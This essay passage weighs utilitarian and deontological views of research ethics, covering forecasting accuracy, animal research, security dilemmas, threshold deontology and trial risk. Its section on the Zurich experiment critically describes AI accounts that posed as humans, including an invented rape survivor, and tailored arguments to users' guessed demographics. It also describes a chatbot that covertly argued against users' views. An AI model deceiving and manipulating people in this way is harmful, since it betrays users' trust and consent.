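Benjamin and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says "50 percent" scores 0.25. The trial leaders' forecasts of their main results also scored 0.25, no better than those of a person who knew nothing about the trials. Their forecasts of whether the trials would finish on time were far worse, scoring 0.52.

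They did know something, though. If we pick one successful and one unsuccessful trial at random, there is about a 76 percent chance that the successful trial had the higher forecast. The leaders could partly tell promising trials from unpromising ones, but they expected too much of them overall. A funder who has to choose between trials could therefore use their forecasts after adjusting them downward. A sensible starting point for later-stage drug trials is an even chance, since Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepImagine*, found that 50.45 percent of 14,451 recent trials had missed their main objectives. (Only one in six of the trial leaders answered the survey, and those who didn't may forecast better or worse.)

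Errors of this size matter only when the decision is close. Suppose a trial uses resources that would otherwise save 50 lives, and will save 100 lives if the drug works. With a 59.6 percent chance of success, running the trial saves 9.6 more lives in expectation than using the resources elsewhere, but with a 43.3 percent chance, it saves 6.7 fewer. If a successful drug would save 1,000 lives instead, the trial is well worth running on either forecast. A utilitarian can therefore accept bad estimates for many studies, as long as she knows roughly how bad they are.

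There is less evidence on how accurate ethics committees are. Baugh and colleagues surveyed 148 chairs of American committees about early trials of new drugs. Ninety-one percent thought their committee did an "excellent" or "very good" job of comparing risks and benefits. Yet 38 percent did not call it "very prepared" to analyze the risks to participants, and 42 percent did not call it very prepared to judge what people would learn from the trial. Nearly three-quarters relied to a great extent on a brochure from the trial's sponsor, who wants the trial to go ahead, while only 8 percent relied that much on outside experts. The chairs were rating their own committees, so the survey doesn't measure how often the committees were right.

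Review committees don't always compare a study's risks with its benefits. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study in which Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 committee panels. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88 percent of cases, but in half of the reviews they did not compare risks with benefits. We don't yet know how well committees would estimate consequences if they regularly tried.

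### Whether language models can do better

Language models might help, because they are trained on far more studies than any committee member has read. They predict the results of survey experiments well. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* covers 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects. The researchers asked GPT-4, now a very old model, to answer as the participants would, and compared its answers across the different versions of each survey. Its predictions were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people, even for experiments that were unpublished when its training data ended. An earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects.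 But the model consistently overestimated how large the effects would be.

The newest evidence comes from machine learning. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to existing programs, ran the experiments, and asked five current models to predict the results. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether a change would help or hurt in 82 percent of cases. Its predictions had an *R*² of 0.49, so they accounted for about half the variation in the results. Under a simple statistical model, someone who always picks the idea with the best prediction gets √*R*² of the gain over an average idea that the truly best idea would give. Here that is √0.49, or 70 percent, which would save a laboratory many wasted experiments. All five models underestimated the large changes, however.

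The results of drug trials are harder to predict. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested models only on trials whose results became public after a fixed date, so the models could not have read the answers. For trials that reported after August 2025, GPT-5 scored 74 percent on whether a treatment would beat its comparison, where guessing would score 50. A small neural network trained on basic facts, such as the size of the trial, scored 68. On whether a trial would meet a particular goal, the small network scored 68 and GPT-5 scored 58. Newer language models may well do better, but a committee relying on predictions that score 74 percent would still be wrong about one trial in four.

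Forecasts are also more useful when forecasters can tell which ones are likely to be right. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered between 14 and 26 percent correctly, and human experts about 20 percent. But the experts were right about 80 percent of the time on results they considered highly predictable, and about 5 percent on those they considered unpredictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent regardless of how predictable they rated the result. A committee would learn more from the experts, because it could ignore their forecasts of results they considered unpredictable.

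Judging the wider effects of research also requires predicting what other scientists will discover. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on questions based on 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 did best at choosing which of four methods would lead to an advance, with 79 percent correct. On whether an advance would happen by a given date, all six models did little better or worse than a coin flip. Their forecast dates also tended to be too late, by more than nine months on average for GPT-5.4. Someone who relied on these forecasts would have too little time to prepare for a dangerous discovery.

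All these studies concern questions with right answers that researchers can look up. There is no similar record of who used a finding to do good or harm, or of how many people stopped trusting doctors because of a particular experiment. The utilitarian has to rely on judgment to estimate such effects.

### Animal research

The debate about animal experiments shows how much can depend on these estimates. Arnason (2020), in *The Emergence and Development of Animal Research Ethics*, points out that utilitarians have defended nearly opposite positions. Peter Singer allows an experiment if it does more good than harm, counting animals' interests equally with similar human interests. But he thinks very few experiments do, so his position comes close to abolishing animal research. R. G. Frey, also arguing as a utilitarian, defended continuing it.

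An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an experiment would cause one unit of suffering to each of 1,000 mice, and would produce 10,000 units of well-being for patients if it led to a treatment. The experiment does more good than harm in expectation if:

*p* × 10,000 > 1,000 × 1

where *p* is the probability that it leads to the treatment. The break-even point is 10 percent. A utilitarian who thinks that *p* is 20 percent should approve the experiment, and one who thinks that it is 5 percent should reject it. If a third thinks that each mouse suffers twice as much, she will want a probability above 20 percent. All three accept the same theory.

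There is some reason to suspect that researchers overestimate *p*. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* reports a survey in which experts forecast whether repeating five preclinical studies, which come before trials in people and often use animals, would reproduce the original results. None of the five attempts did. Excluding forecasts of exactly 50 percent, only 39 percent of the experts' forecasts were on the correct side of 50 percent. Five studies are very few, and anyone optimistic was bound to do badly when all five failed. In preliminary tests, Wang and colleagues also found that language models predicted the results of drug trials *less* accurately after reading evidence from animal and observational studies. The models may have used the evidence badly, but the finding doesn't suggest that human results are easy to predict from animal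 ones.

Low values of *p* favor Singer's position. But a utilitarian also has to consider what would happen without the experiment. If researchers gave the drug to people without first testing it on mice, they might injure volunteers whom the mouse tests would have protected.

Arnason describes the rules for animal research as almost entirely utilitarian. Researchers must keep suffering low, and in Europe they must justify it by the possible benefits. In research on people, however, duties and rights dominate. Nozick called this division "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Tom Regan, who defended animal rights, would reject the experiment on the mice whether *p* was 5 percent or 20, much as an ethics committee would refuse to let doctors infect unwilling patients even if the research was very likely to succeed.

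## May one person's rights give way to other people's benefit?

Better forecasts would not settle every dispute between the two theories. Even if everyone knew that an experiment on mice would lead to a treatment, Singer might approve it and Regan would not. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) examines where the theories conflict when nobody disputes the facts. It presents invented dilemmas that stipulate the results of each choice, then works out what a utilitarian and a Kantian would do.

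They modeled their scenarios on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the operator diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. They based the scenarios on decisions that computer security researchers have faced.

### Three dilemmas from computer security

In a scenario from Kohno and his co-authors, researchers find a security flaw in a wireless medical implant. The manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can fix the software, but doctors still give new patients the implant, which adds ten years to a patient's life. Kohno and his co-authors stipulate that no attacker will ever exploit the flaw, even if everyone hears about it, and that other researchers would learn nothing useful from it. The researchers can either tell nobody or tell the government, the healthcare industry and the public.

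A utilitarian should keep quiet about the implant's flaw. If patients heard about it, some would refuse the implant or have it removed, and would die sooner. Others would keep it and be afraid for no reason. This holds whether well-being consists of health, happiness or getting what one wants, though in the last case we must assume that most patients would rather not know.

A Kantian should disclose the flaw. Patients have a right to decide what to keep in their own bodies, and they can't make that decision properly if somebody hides information from them. On this view, it doesn't matter if most of them would have preferred not to know.

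In the next scenario, a company matches job applicants with employers. Many people suspect that its AI system is biased by race and gender. Thieves steal everything on the company's servers, including old applications and the AI model, and post it online. A research group makes a copy. Many of the applicants then publicly ask everyone to delete the data, and the public copies disappear. The group could use its copy to find out whether the system is biased, how many people the bias has affected, and how to fix it. It would not identify anyone in its paper, but it would have to keep the data in case the company challenged the results.

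A utilitarian should study the data. The theft has already harmed the applicants, and about a hundred times as many people will use the system in the future. (Kohno and colleagues also assume that anyone who loses a place when the system becomes fairer will find another job that she wants.)

A Kantian should not use the data. The applicants meant their applications to be private, and they still have a right to privacy after a thief has published the applications. Using the data would treat these people merely as a means of helping others. The researchers can't write to them for permission without looking up their addresses in the stolen files.

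In the last of the three, a woman who works for a software company also reviews papers for a conference. One paper describes a serious flaw in her employer's product, which the company doesn't know about and would need a long time to fix. She has promised to keep all submissions confidential, and the company's leaders accepted this condition when they let her become a reviewer.

A utilitarian reviewer should tell the company about the flaw. The paper's authors would lose control over the timing, and perhaps some credit, but millions of users could suffer significant harm if the company starts work on the flaw too late. A Kantian reviewer should keep her promise of confidentiality. If every reviewer broke confidentiality for a reason like this, conferences could not run peer review, and reviewers would have no secrets to pass on.

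### How the dilemmas were built

The verdicts are this clear because Kohno and colleagues designed the scenarios to produce them. They started with dozens and dropped those in which the researchers had already acted, those with too many options, those that would take a lot of evidence to resolve, and those on which the theories agreed. In each scenario they kept, one person chooses between two acts and knows almost exactly what each would lead to.

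They also assumed that duties are absolute, and mentioned in a footnote that they ignored duties that a more important duty can override, so the comparison leaves out Ross's theory. The assumption even implies that the trolley operator may not divert the trolley, which many deontologists would deny.

The scenarios show that the theories can conflict, but not how often they do in real research. Kohno and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they also describe cases where the theories agree. In their base case of vulnerability disclosure, researchers who find a flaw in a product must decide whether to tell the manufacturer or the public first. Under both theories, they should tell the manufacturer first. A utilitarian wants the company to fix the flaw before criminals learn of it, and a deontologist doesn't want to expose users to attack.

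They then change the facts so that the manufacturer doesn't care about security, won't fix anything, and would sue to stop the researchers from publishing. Telling the company first would now leave the users worst off, so a utilitarian should go public instead. A deontologist could well agree, since the users have a claim to a warning.

### Changing the facts

We can try the same thing with the three dilemmas, starting with the implant. Even if no attacker ever exploits the flaw, another team could discover it and learn that the first team kept quiet.

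Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure would lead 200 patients to give up the implant. Each loses ten years, so the total loss is 2,000 years of life. Now suppose the researchers say nothing and the truth comes out later. Patients learn that their implant has a flaw and also that experts hid it from them. This time 500 people give up the implant, and 500 others refuse different devices that would have helped them just as much, for a total loss of 10,000 years. If *q* is the probability that the secret comes out, silence is better only if:

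*q* × 10,000 < 2,000

So the researchers should disclose the flaw if the chance of discovery is above 20 percent. If doctors explained the flaw so well that only 50 patients gave up the implant, disclosure would lead to a loss of 500 years, and the threshold would fall to 5 percent. Concealment may therefore not maximize well-being in practice, though the conflict returns if the researchers are nearly certain that nobody will find out.

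The Kantian verdict is also open to question, because informed consent requires disclosing only the relevant facts. In the thought experiment, the flaw will never have any effect, and doctors don't normally list every harmless imperfection in a device. A Kantian could answer that the patient should judge what is relevant. This answer is more convincing in real cases, where nobody could honestly promise her that the risk is zero.

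In the case of the stolen applications, future applicants also have rights, including a right to fair treatment. If rights matter so much, perhaps the researchers should choose the act that leads to the fewest violations. Kohno and colleagues reply that the researchers would still be using the data owners merely as means.

A deontologist can add that the duty to treat applicants fairly belongs to the company. The researchers would invade people's privacy themselves by studying the data, but they wouldn't discriminate against anybody by deleting it. A researcher who accepts side constraints must not break her own duty in order to make the company keep its duty. The future applicants' rights still give her a strong reason to investigate the company in some other way. Ross would find the decision harder, because he would have to weigh the applicants' privacy against the good the study would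 do.

The researchers could probably test the system for bias without reading anyone's application. The thieves also took the AI model, so the researchers could give it pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or gender, and see whether the results change. They would still be using the company's stolen property, and they wouldn't learn how many real people had lost out. Kohno and colleagues deliberately rule out such alternatives to keep the conflict clear, but a real research team should look for them first.

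An act utilitarian also needs to know more than that there are a hundred future users for every applicant, since many of those users may not be affected by the bias. If a fairer system would help one in 50 of them, the study would benefit two people for every applicant whose data it used. The answer then depends on how much those two gain and how much the applicant minds.

The reviewer's employer would presumably hear about the flaw eventually, because the authors want to publish. Breaking her promise gives the company a head start, which may be valuable but is worth less than preventing all the harm to millions of users. A utilitarian must also consider what happens if other researchers find out that she broke it. They might stop submitting papers about flaws to conferences where the affected companies have reviewers, and the companies would then learn of the flaws later.

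The reviewer could also ask the conference chairs to contact the authors. Kohno and colleagues mention this option but worry that the authors might feel they had to agree in order to get their paper accepted. It might also be unfair to other companies, which get no early warning because they have no employees on the committee.

### The University of Zurich experiment

Nobody simplified the facts of the Zurich experiment in advance. The team had many options, and people still disagree about how much harm the experiment did.

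For each post on r/ChangeMyView, language models wrote sixteen replies and another model judged them in a tournament, as Jaidka and Ahmed explain. The system posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies relied on the guesses about the user's age, ethnicity and politics, while others came from a model that the team had trained on comments that had won deltas. Nearly two-thirds of the comments in the released archive appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model doesn't have. The team reported 1,783 comments and 137 deltas in its draft, according to The Decoder, though the archive is somewhat smaller.

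Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the university's ethics committee had reviewed the experiment as one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarization. The committee's advice included following the platform's rules. But the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, so they could not have followed this advice and still run the experiment they wanted.

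The forum's moderators report in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the committee had authorized arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. 404 Media reported that the ethics committee promised a stricter review process and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

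The university first defended the project by comparing its important insights with its minimal risks. An act utilitarian has to compare the project with the team's other options. She needs to know how much more the researchers learned by not asking for consent, and whether that knowledge was worth the extra harm.

Other researchers have since studied AI persuasion without secretly entering a forum. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and others in 18,978 conversations. It measured what people did as well as what they thought. AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at persuading people to give real money to charity.

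*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 participants. Some of them used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their views had shifted by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

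These results came too late for the Zurich team, but it could have chosen similar methods. The study would have lost some realism, though that realism was probably less useful than the researchers thought. An AI account that claimed to be a rape survivor might have changed someone's mind because its argument was good or because the user believed the story. The team compared such comments with those of human users, most of whom were presumably telling the truth about their lives, so it's hard to tell how much of the AI's success came from better arguments and how much from lying.

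The harm was also easier to foresee than in most secret experiments. McCloskey's sheriff can hope nobody will ever find out that the man was innocent. But the Zurich team described its message to the moderators as a planned disclosure step, so it should have expected users to learn the truth, feel betrayed, and wonder which other strangers on the forum were machines.

An act utilitarian should therefore probably condemn the experiment. She might change her mind if she thought that only evidence from a real forum would persuade platforms to defend themselves against AI accounts, or that the users had little trust to lose. Several commenters on Retraction Watch's report said that Reddit was already full of bots, although another, who belonged to a small group there, had no doubt that its members were human.

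A Kantian doesn't need these estimates. People who post on r/ChangeMyView may have agreed to let others try to persuade them, but under rules that banned undisclosed AI, and they didn't agree to let a model read their old posts and guess their ethnicity. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2025) defines deception to include intentionally keeping someone from acquiring a true belief. By that standard, the team deceived users even when its accounts made no false claims about themselves, and the invented survivors and counsellors made the deception worse.

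The researchers pointed out that none of their comments advocated harmful positions, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. This responds to complaints about harm, but The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* quotes a different complaint from the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, that the study was based on "manipulation and deceit with non-consenting research subjects".

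Samia Hurst took a position between the two theories in her interview with Horizons. She would allow a study without individual consent if the risk is low, no other method would work, and the knowledge is worth it. The researchers would also have to explain themselves to the participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She thought the experiment was probably not low-risk because it involved posing as a trauma therapist, though she admitted she might not have foreseen this as a committee member.

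Hurst would also have required permission from the moderators, much as a researcher asks a school's administration before studying its pupils. The moderators say they would have refused. Even if they had agreed, a Kantian could doubt that a few volunteers can give up a right that belongs to each of almost four million users. The moderators' permission would have respected the community's rules without giving each user a say in what happened to her.

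Publishing the results was a separate decision. The users had already been deceived, so a utilitarian might want to publish whatever the team had learned. The moderators also argued from consequences, saying that publication would encourage other researchers to intrude on communities in the same way. A deontologist has another reason to object, because anyone who uses the results is still using people who never agreed to provide them. The deceived users are in a similar position to the job applicants who wanted their data deleted.

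The University of Minnesota researchers who secretly sent flawed code to the Linux developers also had a reason for secrecy, since people who expect a test are likely to check more carefully. The open-source community and other security researchers judged the study unethical, and the Minnesota researchers withdrew their paper.

### Duties that give way when enough is at stake

An absolute duty is fairly easy to defend when keeping it means that a paper about Reddit goes unpublished. Matthew Salganik gives a much harder case in Bit by Bit. A police officer has caught a terrorist who knows the location of a bomb that will kill millions of people. The officer could trick him into revealing it, but a deontologist with an absolute duty not to lie would refuse.

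Threshold deontologists hold that duties bind us only until enough is at stake. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends this view. Even Nozick left open whether people may violate rights to prevent a moral catastrophe.

Suppose that violating a person's right would do her an amount of harm H and would prevent an amount of harm B to other people. Ignoring side effects, the theories can be compared like this:

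| Theory | When the violation is permissible |
|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | B is at least as large as H |
| Threshold deontology | B is at least as large as a threshold T, which is far above H |
| Absolute deontology | Never |

Utilitarians and threshold deontologists disagree about violations that would prevent more harm than they cause (H) but less than the threshold (T). A threshold deontologist says that these violations are still wrong. Ross's duties can also give way, but a threshold deontologist usually sets T so high that she agrees with the absolutist about nearly all ordinary cases.

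Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary. Suppose doctors may infect an unwilling patient only if this will save at least 1,000 lives. Why not 900, or 1,100? It's hard to believe that infecting him would be a terrible wrong if it saved 999 people but justified if it saved 1,000.

The philosopher Larry Alexander noticed an even stranger result. If 999 people are in danger, someone could deliberately endanger one more, which would meet the threshold and allow the doctors to save all 1,000 by infecting the patient. A threshold deontologist can reply that people don't count toward the threshold if somebody endangered them to reach it. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why a thousandth person falling ill by chance should matter so much.

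Moore answers that a real distinction need not have an exact boundary. Nobody can say which grain of sand turns a small pile into a heap, but three grains are not a heap and a truckload is. Similarly, we can be confident that doctors may not infect an unwilling patient to save two people, and that the officer may lie to save millions, without knowing exactly where the threshold lies. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks thresholds can't exist, but it is less useful to an ethics committee with a case between these extremes.

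The committee could set a threshold by convention, as governments do with speed limits. There may be no deep reason for a limit of 50 rather than 52, but a definite limit is better than leaving each driver to decide what is safe. For the same reason, researchers should not decide whether their own study has passed the threshold. They tend to be too optimistic about their results, and they want to publish.

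Another answer is to let the threshold rise with the seriousness of the violation. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, because a small wrong should be easier to justify than a grave one. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes another study that deceived Reddit users without their consent, though much more mildly. Accounts gave awards to users, and some claimed to belong to a human fan although they used the same automated procedure as the openly labeled bots. The researchers planned to explain the experiment in a public post when they published it. An absolute duty not to deceive participants rules out both this study and the Zurich one, whereas a sliding scale requires much less benefit to justify a misleading award than to justify inventing a rape survivor.

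A critic may say that the threshold is still arbitrary, because if T is always ten times H, the choice of ten needs a reason. The theory also begins to look like utilitarianism with extra weight on harm the agent causes. Threshold deontologists can accept part of this, but the extra weight still makes a practical difference, because it forbids a researcher to deceive one person to stop two other researchers from each deceiving someone. Utilitarians also need weights, since they have to compare one person's pain with another's pleasure and, as Card and Smith conceded, there is no agreed way to do it. Uncertainty about weights is therefore a problem for both theories, although this doesn't settle where the threshold is.

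Threshold deontologists must also decide what counts toward the threshold. Suppose a study of the stolen job applications would save each of ten million people one minute of filling in forms. The total saved would be about 19 years, but many deontologists would say that no number of saved minutes can justify violating someone's privacy. They would count only losses that are serious for each person who suffers them, such as being denied work because of race.

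The reviewer with the confidential paper has the best case for crossing the threshold, if the flaw puts millions of people at risk of serious harm. Even she should go to the conference chairs first, because a threshold doesn't justify breaking a promise when she can protect the users without breaking it.

The Zurich team's experiment fell far short of a plausible threshold because it would not have prevented a disaster by itself. At best, it would have produced an estimate of how persuasive certain models were, which other people would have had to use to develop a defense against propaganda. A threshold deontologist can agree with the researchers that the topic was important and still say that they had to ask for consent.

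## How much risk may research impose on people who consent?

Honest researchers who ask for consent can still injure people. Nearly every medical study carries some risk, and if enough people take part, one of them will probably come to harm. An act utilitarian multiplies each possible harm by its probability and counts the result against the study. Absolute duties are harder to apply to risk. Someone who believes it is always wrong to kill an innocent person must still decide whether it is also wrong to take a one-in-a-million chance of killing one.

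### Absolute duties and small risks

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that absolutists have no good answer. An absolutist could forbid every act that might kill an innocent person, but this would rule out far too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which carries some risk of hitting a pedestrian. An absolutist could instead forbid only acts that are certain to kill, but Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that hardly anything is certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply. It would allow doctors to give a volunteer a drug with a 99 percent chance of killing him, provided enough other people stood to gain.

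The obvious compromise is to set a limit. Suppose an ethics committee may approve a study only if its chance of killing a participant is below 1 in 1,000. Five studies arrive, each with a chance of 1 in 4,000, and all of them pass. The probability that at least one of the five kills somebody is:

1 − (1 − 1/4,000)⁵ ≈ 1/800

That is above the limit. The committee may approve any one of the studies, but apparently not all five.

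Judging each study on its own doesn't help. In an example from Jackson and Smith, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. Suppose you may shoot someone who is doing this deliberately, but never someone who is unaware of the danger. For each skier, the chance that he is innocent is just below your limit, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above it. If we judge each shot separately, you may shoot both. But if you could kill both with a single bullet, that act would exceed the limit, and you would have to let twenty people die. It's hard to believe that the number of bullets matters so much. A research team could get around a risk limit in the same way, by dividing a study with a 1 in 800 risk into five smaller ones.

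The limit could apply to the total risk instead. Huemer objects that this would forbid almost any system of criminal justice, because even very careful courts will convict an innocent person over millions of trials. A limit on total risk also makes the verdict depend on irrelevant facts. A committee that had already approved four of the five studies would have to reject the fifth, while a new committee could approve it. If the total included everyone's decisions, a committee might have to reject a safe study because of what researchers in another country had done.

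### A limit for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, defend limits on risk by asking what each individual is entitled to object to. On their view, the limit applies to the risk of wronging a particular person, and nobody has to add up the risks to different people. Neither skier faces a risk above the limit, so you may shoot both, with however many bullets. Likewise, the committee may approve all five studies if different volunteers bear the risk in each.

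This fits the deontological idea that people lead separate lives and nobody suffers the total. But the earlier problem returns if the same volunteer joins all five studies and bears the full risk of each, because her own chance of dying is then about 1 in 800.

Huemer also shows that a limit on each person's risk can lead to terrible choices between small and large groups. Suppose the limit is 10 percent, and a soldier can end a just war in either of two ways, both of which would save far more lives than they take. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10 percent risk, so the limit allows him to destroy a city but not to shoot the man.

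Huemer would give up absolute duties. If certainly violating a duty counts against an act with weight W, a probability *p* of violating it can count with weight *p* × W. This works for duties that can be outweighed, such as Ross's.

Other deontologists have tried to keep the absolute duty while still weighing risks against benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method from Lazar and Lee-Stronach, and from Black, which puts a ceiling on the value of good results. Suppose that saving lives can never be worth more than 100 units, however many lives there are, and that killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then forbidden, even if it would save millions. But a risk *r* of killing someone is worth only −1,000 × *r*, so a large enough benefit can justify any risk below 10 percent. The risk in each of the committee's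 five studies is worth −0.25 units, or −1.25 for all five. If each study produces more than 0.25 units of benefit and the benefits add up, the committee can approve them all. The drawback of the ceiling is that when the benefits are already close to 100 units, saving another million people adds almost nothing, which few people would accept.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, thinks deontologists shouldn't assess risky acts by multiplying the seriousness of violating a duty by the probability of violating it. On his view, duties apply to what people do intentionally, and a change in the risk changes which act a person is doing. He imagines a truck driver who wants to take a shortcut across farmland where children often play, but who sits too high to see them. Taking the shortcut is wrong. It may be required, however, if he is bringing food to a famine during the harvest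 season, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away.

Tenenbaum accepts that probabilities can matter, but he puts more emphasis on finding out the facts. Someone unsure whether her guest is vegetarian should ask before cooking, and someone unsure whether an act would kill a bystander should check first. This is good advice for researchers, who can often test a drug on a few people before giving it to many. But when a committee has found out all it can, it still has to decide whether a risk of 1 in 2,000 is too high.

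### What consent changes

Unlike skiers and pedestrians, research volunteers have agreed to the risk they face. If a volunteer understands a 1 in 2,000 risk and freely accepts it, she waives her claim that the researchers not expose her to it, so they don't wrong her even if she is harmed. An absolute duty not to wrong anyone therefore doesn't forbid every dangerous study, because a risk of harming a volunteer isn't always a risk of wronging her.

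It does make the quality of her consent very important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 volunteers has a 5 percent chance of misunderstanding something essential. The probability that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. An absolutist who refuses to risk enrolling anyone without valid consent could not run this trial, however safe it was. Tenenbaum's advice is more useful here, because researchers can test the volunteers' understanding and exclude anyone who answers incorrectly.

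Volunteers also need to know how uncertain the forecast is. Researchers in Thailand deliberately infected five people with a weakened strain of dengue that they expected to cause only a rash and detectable virus in the blood. Four of the five developed symptoms consistent with dengue (Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*). One possible reason is that earlier infections with related viruses had affected the volunteers' immune systems. Their consent could still be valid if they had agreed to a risk that nobody could estimate well, but not if someone had assured them that they would get nothing worse than a rash.

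A volunteer can't consent for her flatmate. If she might carry the disease home, the problem of risk is the same for the flatmate as for the pedestrian on the way to the airport, and the researchers have to keep that risk very low.

### One person's risk and the total

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose consenting volunteers to a disease. An ordinary field trial of a vaccine needs far more people because researchers wait for participants to catch the disease in daily life. The table compares two invented trials and includes only the serious injuries that the trials themselves cause.

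| | Field trial | Challenge trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30,000 | 100 |
| Risk to each person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected injuries | 3 | 0.05 |
| Chance of at least one injury | 95% | about 5% |
| Verdict under a cap of 1 in 5,000 per person | Allowed | Forbidden |

If both trials would answer the same question equally well, a utilitarian should choose the challenge trial. The cap requires the other trial, even though that trial will almost certainly lead to an injury. Eyal suspects that many scientists made a similar mistake about COVID-19. They called challenge trials too risky because somebody might get hurt, but the chance of at least one injury was probably higher in the field trials.

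A deontologist can reply that claims belong to individuals, and no individual bears three injuries. Each person in the field trial faces a fifth of the risk that each challenge volunteer faces. The volunteers' consent weakens this reply, because if all 100 understand and accept the higher risk, it is unclear whose claim the cap protects.

Contractualists, who ask which rules nobody could reasonably reject, disagree about whether to ask this before or after the outcome is known. Before the field trial starts, each participant may have good reason to accept a tiny risk for the sake of a vaccine. Afterwards, about three people have serious injuries, and it is hard to justify those injuries to them by pointing to many small benefits to others. Anyone who takes the injured people's point of view has a reason to care about the 95 percent chance that someone will be seriously injured, even without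 adding harms together.

Some deontologists might object that researchers in a challenge trial use infection as a means, while infections in a field trial happen anyway. The infection is intentional, but so is a surgeon's cut, and the patient's consent makes a great difference to whether the cut is wrong. In both kinds of trial, the researchers don't intend anyone to suffer a lasting injury.

The utilitarian's comparison also has a weakness, because it assumes that the small trial replaces the large one. If researchers run both, the expected number of injuries rises from 3 to 3.05. A challenge trial can still reduce the total by eliminating bad vaccines early. Suppose challenge trials show that three of four candidates don't work. The four challenge trials add 0.2 expected injuries but make three field trials unnecessary, which avoids 9. A challenge trial can also reveal that a vaccine is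 harmful before thousands of people receive it. Kalimuddin and colleagues describe a dengue study in which volunteers who had received two experimental vaccines in turn became sicker after deliberate infection than unvaccinated volunteers did.

### Turning away willing volunteers

Consent makes it harder to explain why a committee should ever refuse a study because of its risks. Eyal points out that many contemporary Kantians oppose forcing choices on adults for their own good, yet committees forbid studies that both the researchers and the volunteers want. He imagines someone who wants to join an important study that will probably injure her seriously. A utilitarian might keep her out because her injury could damage public trust in research, but a Kantian would find it hard to overrule her for other people's benefit.

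One Kantian answer is that the committee restrains the researcher, not the volunteer. Her consent releases him from a duty to her, but it doesn't give her a right to the experiment. If he thinks he would be treating her as disposable, he may refuse to run it, and a university may refuse to let him use its laboratories. This explains why researchers and universities may decline to take part in a dangerous study, but it doesn't really explain why a committee may stop a willing researcher solely to keep the volunteer safe.

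Kant himself could have said that the volunteer has no authority to accept such a risk. He believed people have duties to themselves, and thought it wrong even to give away a tooth to be transplanted into someone else's mouth. But this reasoning would also condemn people who donate a kidney to a stranger, whom most of us admire.

A Kantian can give a better answer by appealing to doubts about consent. The more dangerous a study is, the more it matters that nobody joins because she misunderstood the form or desperately needs the money. A committee can't examine every volunteer's reasons, so it may set a general limit on risk to protect people whose decision wasn't fully their own. The limit will also exclude some volunteers who know exactly what they are doing. That is a real loss to them, and it suggests that the limit should be higher for small trials in which researchers can test each person's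 understanding.

Utilitarians can justify a refusal more easily, but they can't promise volunteers a fixed upper limit on risk. Eyal thinks that in a catastrophic pandemic, challenge trials with significant risks could be justified if they helped avert disaster.

### Stopping other people's abuses

Eyal also objects that Kantians have trouble explaining why outsiders should stop an abusive researcher. Seth Lazar, describing deontology in *Duty and Doubt*, writes that "you must attend to your own wrongdoing first and foremost". A university that discovered abuse at a partner laboratory could perhaps satisfy such duties by ending the partnership, even if the abuse continued, but most people would expect it to do more.

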